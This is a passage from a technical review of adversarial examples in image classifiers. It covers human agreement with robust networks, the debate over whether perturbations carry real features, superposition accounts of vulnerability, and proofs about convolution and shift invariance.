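These estimates are rough because there were only three human raters, all from the research team, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The comparison also favours people, because the attack targeted only the network. Even so, invalid images account for only about 7 of the 26 points that the best network loses, so most of its mistakes are on images that people can recognise.

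### Robust networks and human categories

If attacks on a robust network sometimes fool people in the same way, adversarial training may teach a network to categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images on which two robust networks disagree. These images should show which network has the more human categories, if any images can, because people will tend to agree with that network.

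The four chosen ImageNet networks were all adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Two are convolutional and two are transformers. One of the transformers, Swin-L, mostly applies attention within small windows of the image.

| Network | Design | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
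| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

To make an image, Reznik and colleagues picked two networks and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. They did not alter the pixels of a photograph. They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of numbers, and searched for numbers that minimised

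−log(first network's probability for "lion") − log(second network's probability for "race car").

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the sum of their negative natural logarithms is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, the sum is about 4.6, so the search succeeded only when both networks were confident. At each step, the search tried 22 variations and moved towards the better ones. It did not use gradients, so gradient masking could not hinder it.

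The targets came from eight ImageNet classes, four of them animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship), which gives 56 ordered pairs. There were six pairs of networks, and taking the three most divisive images for each combination of network pair and target pair gave 1,008 images. All contained object-like forms, though some were hard to describe.

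Sixty people then took part online. Each saw 168 images, and for each one chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

On the images aimed at each network, ResNet-101 matched a person's choice 51.3% of the time, ConvNeXt-L 50.8%, Swin-L 49.3% and ViT-B/16 48.6%. Guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other nine people matched that person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply too confusing to classify. The networks still matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time on images where all ten people agreed, and 48.0% to 52.6% of the time when people said they were certain.

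The experiment's design partly explains this result. The two networks being compared always disagree, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. A single network could still have done much better than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's probabilities, with realistic variation between people, that network matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but the 50% figure exaggerates how far robust networks in general are from human judgment.

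Images aimed at other networks give a fairer measure of that distance. On these, the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench, none of which was used to make the images. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often.

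A second score also took confidence into account, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. On the images aimed at them, the two convolutional networks scored slightly above zero (0.10 for ResNet-101 and 0.15 for ConvNeXt-L), and the two transformers did not differ reliably from zero. Two networks of each kind, with different training recipes, are too few to show that convolution caused the difference, but the result does not support the idea that convolution is why networks differ from people.

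Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer the same within a small distance of each training image, but it does not constrain the network's answers between those neighbourhoods. Suppose each picture is described by a single number. Lions have values from 0 to 10, race cars have values from 90 to 100, and the attack budget allows a shift of up to 4. Any boundary between 14 and 86 classifies every lion and race car correctly, with or without an attack. Suppose people put the boundary at 30, one network puts it at 40, and another puts it at 70. All three are perfectly robust, yet a picture at 55 is a race car to people and the first network and a lion to the second. A picture at 35 is a race car to people and a lion to both networks. Reznik and colleagues searched for pictures in this middle region, where the training objective does not specify the right answer.

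The experiment did not include ordinarily trained networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brings networks closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work with small images in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. This suggests that adversarial training brings some improvement, though a considerable gap remains. As a possible remedy, they propose models that also learn what the images of each class look like. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, such models predicted human choices better than purely discriminative networks did. Nobody has yet tested whether this holds for the category boundaries of ImageNet classifiers.

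## Mislabelled images that still teach: do perturbations carry real features?

GoogLeNet labelled the altered panda a gibbon, although nothing a person can see in the picture resembles one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a network making such an error may be responding to real features rather than malfunctioning. Photographs of gibbons may share faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to tell gibbons from pandas. A network trained for accuracy will use such patterns, and an attacker can then add them to a picture of a panda.

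### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take two classes, cats with the label y = 1 and dogs with the label y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. Its usefulness is

average over images of [ y × f(x) ],

which is positive if the feature tends to be high for cats and low for dogs. Its robust usefulness is the same average under attack,

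average over images of [ the minimum over δ in S of y × f(x + δ) ],

where S is again the set of permitted perturbations. A feature is ρ-useful if the first average is at least ρ, and γ-robustly useful if the second is at least γ, for positive numbers ρ and γ. For a useful, non-robust feature, the first average is positive and the second is negative.

Suppose ear shape has a usefulness of 0.8 and a perturbation can shift it by at most 0.1, so its robust usefulness is 0.7. A faint pattern in the fur has a usefulness of 0.6, but a perturbation can shift it by 1.5. Under attack its usefulness drops to −0.9, so the pattern now indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training doesn't favour ear shape for being robust, because the loss on unaltered images depends only on usefulness.

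### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether perturbations contain useful patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on almost nothing else:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Run 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network assign the target class, keeping the overall size of the change below 0.5 (with pixel values from 0 to 1).
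4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from random weights on these images alone.
6. Test it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

The largest permitted change, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, shifts each value by about 2.3 brightness steps out of 255. The new training set looks to a person like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

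They chose the targets in two ways. One was random. The other always took the next class in the list, so that every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog". They also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of the ImageNet classes into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. These are the accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
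|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class version is the stricter test. Every picture labelled "deer" shows a cat, so a network that learned from the visible animal would call cats deer and score close to zero. The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing, and the shifted label for only 16.2%. It must have learned from the perturbations what distinguishes a deer.

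A control experiment supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the new network was right only 5.8% of the time and gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time. These perturbations evidently contained few usable patterns, so the new network learned the visible animals under the wrong names.

Nakkiran (2019) points out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the result also implies a way to sabotage training. Someone who can imperceptibly alter every training image doesn't need to change the labels. By symmetry, the same perturbations should make the trained network classify cats as birds, and shift the other classes in the same way, about 44% of the time.

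### Removing the fragile patterns

If fragile patterns in the images cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues approximated such images with the help of an adversarially trained network, which should rely mainly on robust features. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels for 1,000 steps to minimise

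‖g(new image) − g(x)‖,

where g gives the numbers that the network computes just before the class scores. The new image then received the label of x. Whatever remained of the starting image was no help in training, because they had picked it without regard to the label.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
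| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt using a robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt using an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), by the same group, treats this result as a counterexample to any claim that ResNets, batch normalisation or gradient descent lead to vulnerability regardless of the data.

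Stronger attacks remove most of this robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. This allows an overall change of about 1.74, more than three times the larger limit in the original test. An adversarially trained network kept 61.6% robust accuracy, but a network trained normally on the rebuilt images kept only 2.0%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found limited robustness under AutoAttack. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. If so, these results don't refute the original idea, but nobody in this debate has produced a training set that makes normally trained networks robust to large perturbations.

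### Objections to the relabelling experiment

If the target labels are chosen at random, a classifier could still learn them from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Among images labelled "cat" at random, half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the attack. The perturbation raises the average to 0.1, a faint but consistent clue to the label. If the labels are swapped instead, every image labelled "cat" shows a dog, and the perturbation raises the feature only from −1 to −0.9, which still indicates a dog.

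Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the random targets, but only 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the next-class targets. The 43.7% accuracy from next-class targets is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from random targets. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the next-class version for this reason.

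The definition also has a loophole, because a robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, as Goh showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). An attack would then change only the useless part. But a new network trained on such perturbations would learn nothing that helped on ordinary images, whereas the networks in the experiment did learn something that helped.

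Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% accuracy on test images, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training set. Wallace then discarded every correctly labelled image and trained a new network on the remaining 18,768 mislabelled, unperturbed images. The new network classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which the first network's labels pass on what it has learned.

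Engstrom and colleagues accept that something like this happens but argue that it supports their account. The first network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network would learn the same association from that mistake, which would help it recognise real frogs. The method also worked when the new network had a different architecture, so it can't have depended on copying weights. This seems a fair answer, although Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from wrong labels even when no attacker has added a hidden pattern to the images.

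### Perturbations that teach nothing

The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fool a network without containing useful patterns. An ordinary attack on a picture of a dog, aimed at "airplane", may make the picture bluer, because airplanes often appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks from different random starting points and minimised

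loss(attacked network, altered image, target class) + average loss(other ten networks, altered image, true class).

The result must fool the attacked network while the other ten still classify the image correctly. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network and repeated the next-class experiment, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value:

| Perturbations | Fool a newly trained network | Correct answers after relabelled training | Shifted answers after relabelled training |
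|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both methods fooled the attacked network at least 98.6% of the time. But Nakkiran's perturbations rarely transferred to other networks, and a network trained on the perturbed images learned the wrong labels. These perturbations exploit quirks of one network, which is what "bugs" means in this debate.

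Adversarial vulnerability can also arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule could classify the images robustly, but a ResNet-18 that learned them almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, changed its prediction on nearly every test image after a tiny perturbation. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so memorising the wrong labels had caused the vulnerability.

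Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all perturbations exploit useful features, and that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as some do. They also noted that their new network's answers followed the hidden patterns more often than the visible animals, by 43.7% to 16.2%. That result depends on the setup. In Nakkiran's version with ordinary attacks, the answers followed the visible animals more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

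Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each mechanism is. They trained four more networks like the attacked one and calculated how much a perturbation changed their average output. They then divided this change by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the output barely changed, so the perturbation exploits a bug. A score near 1 means that the output changed about as much as if the image had changed class. The two mechanisms lie on a continuum. On ordinary networks, weak attacks often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed features that the networks shared.

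Bugs were also much less stable. Crawford and colleagues mirrored the altered images and slightly cropped, rotated and recoloured them. The classifier still gave ordinary adversarial images their false label 95.1% of the time, but it did so only 3.9% of the time for images made by Nakkiran's method, usually returning to the correct label.

There is also a dispute about whether the shared patterns deserve to be called real features. Li, Wang and colleagues rebuilt images from Tiny-ImageNet to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained networks on them by several methods. Supervised networks learn from labels. Contrastive networks learn to recognise altered copies of the same image, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. A simple classifier then used what each network had learned. These are its accuracies as a share of what the same method achieved with ordinary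 images:

| Features in the images | Supervised | Contrastive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly robust | 88.0% | 77.5% | 86.1% |
| Mainly non-robust | 64.5% | 7.4% | 14.1% |

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They extracted these features from a supervised network, which may have favoured supervised learning. However, the robust features also came from a supervised network, and they worked with every method. Non-robust features predict labels, so they are real in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues defined. They may matter mainly to networks trained to tell classes apart, which would fit the discrimination claim.

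### Features that overlap

On a rival account, the weakness lies in how networks store features. A layer's output is a list of numbers, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers describe. In n dimensions, at most n directions can be perpendicular. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions must let some overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives ResNet-18 as an example. It computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers, so the directions for the classes can't all be perpendicular.

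Three features in a plane show the effect. Point them 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two is −0.5. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. To read feature 1, the network takes the dot product with v₁ and gets

a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

When only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which makes all three correct. Overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. But an attacker can change several features at once. Raising a₁ by 0.2 and lowering the other two by 0.2 each raises the first reading by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, twice as much as if the features were perpendicular.

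This symmetrical arrangement distorts the readings but never changes which is highest. Four features pointing east, north, west and south can produce a wrong answer. Suppose east has a strength of 1 and north 0.8, so the network answers "east". If an attacker raises west from 0 to 0.3, the east reading falls to 0.7 and the network answers "north", even though east is still the strongest feature and the attacker changed neither east nor north.

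Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such networks use more superposition when each feature is rarely present, so Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks with different feature frequencies. Attacks generally did more damage to networks with more superposition, although the damage dipped where features had settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

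Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they compared ResNet-18s adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets. To each network they fitted sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's output from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, and Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition. However, a network that has learned not to rely on fragile patterns may have fewer features to store, so the account of Ilyas and colleagues could also explain the result.

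Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap more directly. Their small networks received evidence for several classes, passed it through a narrow layer, and had to name the class with the most evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks failed to produce a single wrong answer. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy fell sharply:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
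|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The perturbations also closely matched the direction calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This match is less informative than it seems, because an attack that follows the gradient of a linear network moves in roughly that direction anyway.

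They then inserted a narrow layer before the class scores of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted well how an attack would affect the scores of classes it was not aimed at (a correlation of 0.89). An attack that turned a truck into a car, for instance, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

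Yet the wider layer did not make the transformers much more robust. At a budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The small gain is also evidence against overlap in the final layer as the main cause. The ResNet-50 that Ilyas and colleagues attacked had 2,048 final features for ten classes, and its robust accuracy was still 0% at the larger budget. Overlap in earlier layers could be responsible, but these experiments didn't vary it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and leave open whether it is necessary.

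### Changing the data, the width or the architecture

The two accounts are compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from the relabelled images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. But the accounts imply different ways of making a network robust.

Removing fragile patterns from the training images helped, as it should if they are to blame, though mainly against small perturbations. If overlap is to blame, the data should matter through which features occur together, because that affects how a network arranges them. The evidence for this so far comes mostly from small networks. Stevinson and colleagues found that perturbations transferred between networks only 5% of the time when the features in the training data were unrelated. Networks trained on features that occurred together in a fixed pattern arranged them in nearly the same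 way, and the rate rose to 98%.

Extra width shouldn't help by itself if the problem is fragile patterns, since a wider network can still use them to lower its loss. It should help if the problem is overlap and the number of features stays the same. Extra width did help in the small networks, but not in the transformers when only the layer before the class scores was widened. Widening every layer would be a less clear test, because larger networks tend to store more features.

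Neither account requires convolution. Stevinson and colleagues found the same link between overlap and the effects of attacks in ResNet-50 and in MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations, which suggests that different designs pick up some of the same patterns.

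But that experiment predates the vision transformer, and Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of the patterns. Convolution could still be partly to blame if it makes fragile patterns easier to learn. One could test this by training a vision transformer on the relabelled images and comparing its accuracy on ordinary photographs with a convolutional network's.

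## Proofs about convolution: random networks and shift invariance

A proof can cover nearly every network of a given design, not just those trained for an experiment. Mathematicians have proved that most convolutional networks with random weights are fragile, but they had already proved the same for networks without convolution. A result more specific to convolution is that translation invariance can bring the boundary between two classes much closer to the images.

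### Networks with random weights

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied fully connected networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. The networks use ReLU, have a fixed number of layers, and become much narrower from each layer to the next. For most of these networks and almost any input x, a change of about

‖x‖ ÷ √d

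is enough to flip the decision, up to a logarithmic factor. Here d is the number of input values, and ‖x‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares.

For the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, the change is about 1/388 of the image's norm. If the pixel values are typically around 128, that is about a third of a brightness step per value. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so the actual change could be several times larger. It can't be much smaller in general, because flipping the sign of even a single linear score with random weights takes a change of about this size.

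Daniely and Schacham conjectured that convolutional networks behave in the same way. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved a version of this with a geometric argument, which is easiest to follow for a fully connected network that answers "cat" when its output is positive and "dog" when it is negative:

1. Treat the image as a point in a space with d dimensions. All points with the same norm form a sphere.
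2. The random weights favour no direction in this space. A fixed image and a random network therefore behave like a fixed network and a random point on the sphere.
3. Suppose the activation functions are odd, which means that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Opposite points on the sphere then get opposite labels, so "cat" and "dog" each cover half of it.
4. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies close to the boundary between any two halves. A random point is therefore almost certain to have the other label nearby.

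The band around the equator that contains 95% of a sphere's surface reaches 72 degrees north and south on an ordinary globe, but only 0.3 degrees on a sphere in 150,528 dimensions. Any other boundary that divides the sphere in half, however crooked, has at least as many points near it as the equator does. This kind of result is called an isoperimetric inequality.

ReLU is not an odd function, so one label could cover almost the entire sphere. Daniely shows that this is unlikely if the network has a fixed number of layers and enough channels (feature maps) in each. With odd activations, only the first layer has to be convolutional, and the rest can have any width and depth.

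Convolution complicates the second step. A filter sees one patch at a time, so turning the whole image in its space is no longer equivalent to turning the weights. Daniely instead applies the same rotation to the channel values at every position, and d then counts the channels per position instead of all the input values. For odd activations and an even number of channels, the theorem guarantees that a change of at most

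τ ÷ √(d − 2)

times the norm flips the decision with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), for any τ one chooses. If the first layer is fully connected, d is 150,528, and a τ of 9.8 gives a 90% chance of success with a change of 2.5% of the norm. If the first layer is convolutional and the input is a colour photograph, there are only three channels. Even without the requirement of an even number, the guaranteed change would be larger than the image itself.

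Daniely and Mehalel recovered the smaller scale for convolutional networks in 2026, with d again counting all the input values. They prove that, with high probability, the output at the original image is at most some constant a, its slope there is at least some constant C, and the slope changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Suppose a is 3 and C is 1. Moving six units against the slope, which stays at least 2/3, lowers the output by at least 4, so an output of 3 becomes negative. If the input values are scaled to a typical size of 1, a colour photograph has a norm of 388, so six units are about 1.5% of it. The full proof shows that a single gradient step is enough, whereas Daniely's argument gives no method for finding the perturbation.

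This proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for ReLU too. Every layer, including the input, needs enough channels relative to the logarithm of the number of positions. That logarithm is about 11 for a 224×224 image, so three colour channels are probably too few. The number of channels also must not grow much from layer to layer, but ResNet's first layer increases it from 3 to 64. So neither theorem gives a useful guarantee for an ordinary classifier of colour photographs.

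In both proofs, the fragility comes from random weights and a large number of dimensions, which fully connected networks also have. Shared filters make the argument harder but do not cause the fragility.

Training could in principle produce weights far from typical random ones, and adversarial training does make networks much more robust. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on trained networks of two to eight layers that classified digits as even or odd. They scaled each image to a norm of 28, so that ‖x‖ ÷ √d was 1, and could flip the classification of most of 1,000 images with changes of a few units. There are also proofs for some trained two-layer networks, for example in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023).

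### Why random noise rarely crosses the boundary

If the boundary is so close, one might expect random noise to cross it often. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, explain why it rarely does. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance ε. Noise moves the image to a random point within a distance δ. The chance that this point lies across the boundary is at most

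½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. Even if the noise is ten times as large as the adversarial perturbation, the chance is at most one in ten million. A random direction in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the direction that leads to the boundary. Noise of size 10ε typically moves the image only about 10ε ÷ 55, or 0.18ε, towards or away from it.

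Sutton and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks. For each test image that a gradient attack could change, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as large as the smallest successful attack they had found:

| Dataset and network | Input values | Images changed by the attack | Share of those also changed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, small network | 784 | 53.0% | 57.4% |
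| CIFAR-10, small network | 3,072 | 90.0% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | 1.4% |

(The small networks each told two classes apart, and their figures are medians over several pairs of classes.)

Noise became less effective as the number of input values grew, as the theorem predicts. But if the boundary were flat, 2,000 attempts should have succeeded on only about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, and they succeeded on 40.6%. Real boundaries may curve around the images, or the attack may have missed nearer parts of the boundary because it searched in only one direction for each image.

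The gap between the classes helps to hide the weakness. Sutton and colleagues proved that noise continues to cause errors in any number of dimensions if the images of each class reach right up to the boundary. With a gap of fixed width, the chance of an error shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Adding a lot of noise to the CIFAR-10 training images lowered accuracy considerably and did little to protect the network against attacks. None of these proofs involves convolution.

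### A white dot and a black dot

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) proved a result that does depend on translation invariance. It considers two classes, each containing a single image. One image has a white dot with the value 1 on a grey background of zeros, and the other has a black dot with the value −1 in the same place on the same background.

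A linear classifier can tell the two images apart using only that one pixel. The images are a distance of 2 apart, and the best boundary lies halfway between them. An attacker therefore needs a change of size 1, which turns the dot grey and removes the only evidence of the class.

A translation-invariant classifier must also recognise the dots everywhere else. If it is also linear, a white dot scores exactly the weight of its pixel, and a black dot scores minus that weight. The classes are only as far apart as the pixel with the smallest weight allows. If the squared weights have to add up to 1, the smallest weight is largest when all d weights are equal, at 1/√d. The gap between the classes shrinks from 2 to 2/√d:

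| Image size | Change needed without invariance | Change needed with invariance |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 1 | 1/28 = 0.036 |
| 224×224 | 1 | 1/224 = 0.0045 |

Because the weights are equal, the classifier's output depends only on average brightness. In the 28×28 image, the white dot makes the pixel values add up to 1. Darkening all 784 pixels by slightly more than 1/784 makes the total negative, so the classifier labels the image "black dot", although the dot is still almost perfectly white.

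Singla and colleagues extended the result to trained networks with two layers and no biases. They used the theory of infinitely wide networks to predict exactly what such networks learn. The fully connected network learns the boundary halfway between the two images, while the convolutional network with global average pooling learns a boundary based on average brightness. Networks of finite width gave similar results in their experiments.

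A translation-invariant network can still be robust. A convolutional network with biases could add up how far pixels rise above 0.5 and subtract how far others fall below −0.5. It would recognise the dots in every position, and an attacker would need a change of at least 0.5 whatever the size of the image. Training evidently didn't produce this solution. The example therefore supports a weaker form of the convolution claim, that the architecture makes training tend towards a fragile solution but doesn't make that outcome unavoidable.

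### Invariance and robustness on real images

Singla and colleagues' best-controlled experiment on real data varied a network's shift invariance while leaving most of its design unchanged. They trained networks on 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, each network with 1,000 filters as large as the image. A filter that size fits in only one position, so the network works like a fully connected one. Repeating the image beyond its edges gives the filter more positions and makes the network more invariant. After a random cyclic shift, the network gave the same label 18% of the time with no repetition and 98% of the time with the most. The more invariant networks were less robust.

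On CIFAR-10, AlexNet gave an image the same label after a shift 35% of the time and a fully connected network did so 29% of the time, compared with more than 75% for several ResNets. The ResNets were more accurate on clean images but lost accuracy faster as the adversarial attacks grew stronger. On ImageNet, AlexNet was again the least shift-invariant and most robust of the convolutional networks. Two vision transformers that kept the same label 78% and 84% of the time were more robust than two ResNets that did so 87% and 88% of the time, although all four were trained on the same datasets.

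These comparisons are weaker evidence, because AlexNet also differs from a ResNet in depth, accuracy and many other ways. The attack was also fairly weak, with ten steps from a single random start, so some of the robustness might disappear under AutoAttack.

Singla and colleagues also found a case in which convolution helped. They made two artificial datasets with 2,000 values per example. In one, the examples were random vectors at right angles to each other. In the other, they were waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. These are the average sizes of the perturbations needed to fool each network, so higher is more robust:

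| Data and network | Dataset size 50 | Dataset size 100 | Dataset size 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The shifts of a single random vector span the whole space. An invariant network has to fit both classes into that space, which leaves little distance between them. A shifted wave, by contrast, is a mixture of the sine and cosine waves of the same frequency, which the class already contains, so invariance adds nothing new to separate. On this account, how much invariance reduces the distance between classes depends on the images. Photographs are neither random vectors nor pure waves, so the proof doesn't determine how large the reduction is for them.

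Some researchers hope that building in more symmetry will have the opposite effect. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) combines ordinary filters with filters designed for rotation and scaling, with the aim of making convolutional networks more robust without adversarial training.

### Small filters and fine patterns

Convolution may also influence what adversarial perturbations look like. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next. Adversarial perturbations of convolutional networks tend to contain a lot of high frequencies. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) argue in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* that small, shared filters are partly responsible.

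Caro and colleagues base their argument on the uncertainty principle from Fourier analysis, by which a pattern confined to a small area can't also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. For example, a filter one pixel wide responds equally to every frequency, while one that averages the whole image responds only to overall brightness. They proved that shrinking the filters shifts what a network learns towards high frequencies. The proof covers only linear networks, which have no activation functions, but they found the same tendency in experiments with nonlinear ones.

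To see which signals different designs pick up, they added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, in training and testing alike. The pattern was different for each class and contained only low, medium or high frequencies. Without it, the linear networks in this test were right about 40% of the time. These are the accuracies of the versions with three layers, including a fully connected one from an earlier account of the work, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*:

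| Design | Low-frequency pattern | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small filters, not shared | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Shared filters as large as the image | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Networks made full use of the finer patterns only when their filters were both small and shared. Depth also mattered, since a single layer of small shared filters reached only 53.6% on the high-frequency pattern. This is good evidence that convolution makes some fragile patterns easier to learn, which is consistent with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. However, the images have to contain useful fine detail. The frequency bias did not appear in the same way on handwritten digits or Fashion MNIST, which have little of it.

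A preference for high frequencies does not necessarily make a network more vulnerable to attacks. Ortega Caro and colleagues report that larger filters or a vision transformer reduced the preference but not the overall vulnerability.

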